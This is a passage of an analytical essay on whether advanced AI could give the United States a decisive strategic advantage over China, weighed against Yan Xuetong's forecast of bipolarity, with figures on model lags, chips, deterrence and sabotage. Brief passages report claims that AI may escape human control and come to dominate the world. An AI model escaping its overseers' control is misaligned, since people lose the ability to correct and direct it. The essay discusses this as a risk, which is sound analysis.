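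His other argument concerns resources that nobody owns yet, above all solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 60 percent of world output might claim only 60 percent of these resources, which would leave its share unchanged. Its share would grow if the first to arrive could take nearly everything, but Davidson leaves open whether it could. Even proportional claims could make a temporary lead permanent. A country that had 90 percent of world output when it claimed the solar system's energy would keep that energy after others caught up in technology. A state with a short lead would need an irreversible step like this to stay dominant, but taking it would give other states an obvious reason to intervene.

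Davidson thinks a single company could also outgrow the rest of the world, but probably wouldn't. If it began with $1 trillion of machines that doubled every month, it would pass the rest of the world's $400 trillion in nine months.

### The limits of cleverness in war

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks military AI would give its first owner a smaller advantage than people expect. Opponents in war make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Weisiger gives the example of Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The plan worked, but if Allied generals had understood it sooner, they could have encircled the attackers. AI might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with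 jamming and netting. Modern firepower also destroys equipment so quickly that an army's success depends on how fast its country can replace what it loses.

This argument is persuasive about a country that adds AGI to an otherwise ordinary army, but less so if the country's industry is also growing at the speeds Davidson discusses, because it could then replace its losses far faster than its enemy. At 100 times normal speed, a six-month lead is worth 50 years of military progress, according to the reader who debated Davidson, and netting would not help much against weapons that far ahead.

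### Sabotage before the lead is decisive

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that sees a rival approaching a strategic monopoly to disable the rival's AI project. It could start with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it already exists. The leader could bury its data centres, but construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the work.

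Katzke and Futerman argue that if a state races to develop AI, rivals who can spy on the project can copy it and keep up, while rivals who cannot have a reason to attack. They conclude that states should prefer mutual restraint. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state with these preferences races only if it expects the other to race.

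The conclusion depends on those numbers. A government that felt sure it could control its AI and survive any attack might give winning alone a value above 10, and it would then race regardless of what its rival did. Katzke and Futerman also expect a government to go ahead if it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own project and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back.

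Oscar Delaney estimates the probability of the sabotage scenario in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China will then attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. The other 75 percent includes cases in which China sees no such threat, perhaps correctly, so it is not the chance of American dominance.

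States may not know when to act. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, recalls that British and American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. He expects no equivalent for superintelligence. Delaney similarly notes that the United States could add compute in small steps and never cross an obvious line, but he argues that vague limits can still deter. His example is Russia, which is more careful because it does not know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down its aircraft. The comparison is imperfect because NATO can see an aircraft on radar, while a research breakthrough may stay hidden for months.

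### Whether a second strike survives

Even a country whose economy outgrew the rest of the world's would still face other countries' nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic strength but little power to coerce it.

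To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy every weapon at once, stop the order to fire, or shoot down whatever was launched. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI would help with all three, but probably not enough. One surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Defenders can hide missile trucks with netting and decoys, which do not require advanced AI. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation even if the government is gone. No president could test the plan before risking American cities on it. They concede that very rapid AI progress could change this if the attacker improved faster than the defender adapted.

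Pimpale (2026) argues the opposite in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He says the high cost of defence, rather than physics, has protected second strikes. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for far less than the defender must spend to stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the state leading in AI could afford a missile shield and enough radar satellites to hunt for submarines and mobile launchers.

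His figures do not quite support this. The example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, but he forecasts a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's. He bases his expected savings partly on two rocket companies, where production accounts for 31 to 51 percent of spending. If AI made all their research and administration free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the savings would have to come from cheaper production, though he argues that part of production is office work too.

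Davidson's growth argument also applies to deterrence, because a rich enough state could outspend its rival and build the shield anyway. But the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States still has no defence against a full Russian attack. Rehman adds that AI will help to hide weapons as well as find them, for example with underwater drones that imitate submarines. A lead of a few months looks too short to overcome these obstacles, though one worth decades of military progress might be enough.

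### A winner that is not a state

The country that wins might also lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "highly likely and the default" if people automate AI research at full speed. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they point out that a decisive lead requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. Slower progress would be safer but would give rivals time to catch up. If control failed, a single power that was not a state might dominate the world. Bostrom's definition allows this outcome, but Yan's theory of states does not address it.

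### Where this case and Yan's conflict

Yan and these writers do not appear to have responded to one another, so their disagreement has to be inferred from their separate texts. They differ on three premises.

Yan's thesis depends on technology spreading fast enough for China to stay near the United States but too slowly for India or Germany to catch up with both, while the case for dominance depends on it hardly spreading at all. If most countries keep hedging by dealing with both superpowers, as Yan predicts, Davidson's bloc would struggle to keep its technology from China or hold on to its bare majority of world output.

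They also differ on whether growth speeds up. If the American economy grew somewhat faster than China's for two decades, China's would still be larger relative to America's than the Soviet economy was at its peak. If AI raised American growth to 30 percent a year and Chinese growth to only 10 percent, China's economy would fall to that relative size in about three years.

The remaining premise is that deterrence will hold. Yan's uneasy peace depends on it, while a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage only if deterrence failed. His forecast of two superpowers could be wrong whether or not deterrence holds.

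## What 2026 has shown about the gap between the United States and China

On 10 January 2026 Yan summarised a central argument of his new book on the decade to 2035. He wrote that the digital capabilities of China and the United States "may far exceed those of other countries", and that the gap in power between the two may shrink. The AI models released in 2026 mostly fit this forecast. The best Chinese models were two to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the test. The United States had a much larger lead in chips and money, but had not yet turned it into a comparable lead in released models.

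### Yan's forecast for 2035

Yan expects the two countries to become more alike as they draw level, because governments copy methods that seem to work for a rival. His example is the CHIPS and Science Act, under which the Biden administration subsidised American chip factories. He sees this as an imitation of China's mix of state support and market incentives. But the US government had already helped fund a chip research consortium in the 1980s to compete with Japan, so it did not need to learn the idea from China.

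He also expects the risk of war to fall. He argues that a much stronger state tends to seek a quick victory, while states of similar strength respond to each other in kind and so find each other more predictable. He adds that the US-Soviet rivalry was more likely to lead to war in its early years than after the two sides reached a rough balance.

The summary treats AGI mainly as a danger that both countries share. Yan warns that it might act against human will, with consequences "no less severe than nuclear winter". He expects Washington and Beijing to agree on rules for AI and AGI first and then seek other countries' support, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. He does not consider whether AGI could put one country far ahead of the other, although he expects the digital economy to become the world's main source of wealth. His forecasts of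 a narrower gap and a lower risk of war assume that neither country gains such a lead.

Almost every prediction in the English translation, which Yan reviewed, contains the word "may", so the predictions will be harder to check than his earlier ones. Some are still specific, such as his expectation that Brazil will adopt Chinese technical standards and Japan will adopt American ones. This suggests that technology will leave countries less room to hedge than he predicted in 2020.

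In New Delhi on 24 February, Yan rejected the idea of a "G-2" in which the United States and China would lead the world together. President Trump had revived the term before meeting Xi Jinping in October 2025. According to StratNews Global's *G-2 Not Feasible, G-0 Era Coming, Says Chinese Expert* (2026), Yan said that the United States and the Soviet Union had never led jointly and that the coming decade would have no leader at all. This fits his thesis, because bipolarity does not require the two superpowers to cooperate. His remarks are harder to reconcile with his prediction that the two will write the world's AI rules, unless they cooperate on one danger, in this case AI, and compete over nearly everything else, as Washington and Moscow did.

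### The gap in released models

The newest comparison covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag at release as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. A single reading can mislead because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, then drops suddenly. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot had unveiled the model on 23 October. Counting from that date would cut the 64-day lag to 52 days.

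Open-weight models are an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, nearly twice as far as Kimi. Some Chinese companies also keep their best models closed. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without publishing its weights and claimed that it rivalled models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). If Alibaba's claim is correct, China is closer to the United States than Raschka's figures suggest.

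Developers' own results can overstate their models' abilities, however. In April the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about two months behind the American frontier, but CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind. Most of the difference came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. The model scored 97 percent on a mathematics competition, against 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44 percent against 78 on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times those of DeepSeek's model.

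Later Chinese models came closer to American ones. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, similar overall to an OpenAI model from the previous December, a lag of about six months. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January at four months. Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer than both Chinese models in these official tests, so the gap may really have narrowed. But a private test might also show Kimi further behind than Raschka does.

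The lag has caused the most alarm in cybersecurity. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated software attacks on its own, and gave access only to selected partners. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found similarly strong abilities in a Chinese model that anyone could download. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly reported that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity.

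Other measurements suggest that six months is still about right. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that range for GLM-5.3. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The committees have better reason to worry that a model anyone can download is now about six months behind one that its maker thought too dangerous for general release.

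Most of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company released an equally capable model two months after that, the real lag would be five months, minus any time the Chinese company had kept its own model private.

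### What a few months are worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach about 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. If two countries' models improve at that rate and one country is *L* months behind, the leader's models can handle tasks roughly 2^(*L*/3.6) times as long.

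| Lag | Leader's task length divided by follower's | Follower's task length when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro in December, Raschka) | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 4 months (open-weight average for 2026, Epoch AI) | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 7 months (illustration) | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, CAISI) | 4.7 | 6 hours |

The doubling time matters as much as the lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind but calculates a ratio of only 1.74, because it estimates that closed models take 5.5 months to double. With METR's newer doubling time, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3.

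A seven-month lag is the difference between a model that can do about a day's work and one that can do more than three days' work. This is a large commercial advantage, but people can often break a long job into parts that the weaker model can manage. The ratio between the lengths of work the two models can do stays at 3.8 unless the lag or the doubling time changes, so the leader would pull away only if its rival fell further behind or progress sped up. In the growth example from the 2025 debate, a six-month lead became overwhelming only once output was doubling in days or weeks.

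### Whether automated research is widening the gap

AI already does a good deal of AI research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Released Chinese models did not fall further behind during those months, as they should have if AI's research work were already giving American companies a compounding advantage. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in July, and its successor was 64 days behind in November.

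The gap could still be widening between models that the public cannot use. Anthropic and the House committees say that Chinese companies have used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers in bulk and train their own models on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that Chinese companies use American models to speed up their own research. Neither method works on a model that an American company keeps to itself. A company that automated its research with such a model could extend its lead for months while the gap between released models stayed the same.

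An American company that kept its best models for its own research would give up revenue, and Chinese companies can automate research too, with models only a few months behind. If American companies do have a growing private lead, Chinese developers should eventually take much longer to match one of their releases. By early December 2026, this had not clearly happened.

### Chips, money and algorithms

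Anthropic cites an analysis of the plans of Huawei and the American chip company Nvidia, which projects that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls.

Chinese companies can use more computing power than Huawei's chips provide. Some train their models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which the export controls do not cover. Others obtain smuggled chips. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

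The investment gap is also large. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Anthropic alone had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A state's past spending and a company's future commitments are not strictly comparable, but no plausible adjustment would put China ahead.

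In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, partly explained how Chinese models stay so close anyway. He wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A company could perform that many operations in about two months with 50,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, running at 40 percent of their top speed. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips in early 2025, though some were slower than the H100. A large Chinese company therefore probably has enough chips for a training run of this size, and it can learn many of the algorithms from published work or from people who change jobs.

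Kaplan's statement is in tension with the case Anthropic made in May, when it wrote that most past gains had come from using more compute. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test ideas. Anthropic had similarly argued that an advantage in compute grows into an advantage in algorithms. If so, a shortage of chips limits how fast China can discover new methods more than it limits the size of the models it can train. The American lead in chips would then produce a lasting lead in models only if American companies could keep their discoveries from spreading.

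### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May paper describes two possible outcomes for 2028, when the company expects AI to be transforming the economy and the military balance. In one, Washington has stopped smuggling, closed off overseas data centres and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling at the rate METR has measured, that lead would mean American models could complete tasks 10 to 100 times as long as Chinese models could.

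In the other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts the models faster in its economy and armed forces and sells them cheaply abroad, so it could gain the advantage even though they are slightly weaker.

At the end of 2026, the gap in chips resembled the first scenario more closely, but released models were closer to the second. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, as it did in Amodei's 2025 essay, and those policies now include help for American companies selling AI abroad. Anthropic also leaves out the possibility that Washington tightens the controls and China still keeps up, which Kaplan's account of algorithms makes easier to imagine.

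Even the first scenario falls short of a decisive strategic advantage. Anthropic expects an "ongoing contest for advantage" rather than a race with a finish line, and China would still have its nuclear weapons. But a growing two-year lead would be a serious problem for Yan's thesis. In that scenario, Chinese AI companies find few customers outside "a narrow group of autocracies", so most countries could no longer hedge between two suppliers of advanced technology.

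The two scenarios are also part of a dispute over chip sales. Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, has long argued that export controls push Chinese companies to develop their own chips. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips before the controls began and that China still cannot make the most advanced ones in quantity. It quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge" and doubted that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own. Anthropic has the stronger case for the next few years because Huawei's output is so small, but Nvidia's argument is stronger over the ten years that Yan's forecast covers, since Chinese chipmakers would have time to improve and a guaranteed market at home.

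### What foreign-policy experts expect

Between April and June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked experts how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, on a scale from two or three to dozens. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Forty-six percent leaned towards two or three actors and 54 percent towards dozens. Only 10 percent chose a point near the middle.

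An "actor" in the survey can be a company as well as a state, so the result does not show whether Yan's thesis or the case for dominance is better supported. Three frontier companies could all be American, or they could be split between the United States and China. Dozens of companies could also all be in those two countries. If dozens of states could build frontier AI, that would weaken both arguments, but the survey does not distinguish this case from the others.

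The respondents were not a representative group either. The council recruited them from its own members and a network of partner institutes, and 84 percent of those who gave their location were in North America. The average also depends heavily on the respondents' ages, since 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 and over.

### Prospects for joint rules

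Yan and Anthropic disagree about when the two countries are most likely to cooperate on AI. Yan expects cooperation as their strength becomes more equal. Anthropic thinks safety talks have the best prospects while the United States is far ahead, and it fears that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing. The Cold War offers some support for both views. Washington and Moscow signed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1968, when the United States still had far more warheads. But they didn't agree to the first limits on their own missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in launchers.

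The AI dialogue between the two governments has a small precedent from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. By September 2026 both governments were voicing concern about AI's wider risks, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The council's respondents most often chose a deal between Washington and Beijing as the route to a binding international agreement, but more than 80 percent expected the world's AI rules to have little coherence by 2035.

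In November, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the online article *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

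The essay is good evidence that the view that AGI is a shared danger extends beyond scholars like Yan, though it does not commit Beijing to any rule. It also shows that the party's journal takes seriously the process that American writers expect to produce a decisive lead. If the Chinese government believed the United States was close to an intelligence explosion, it would have a strong reason to negotiate and, if talks failed, to attempt the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect.
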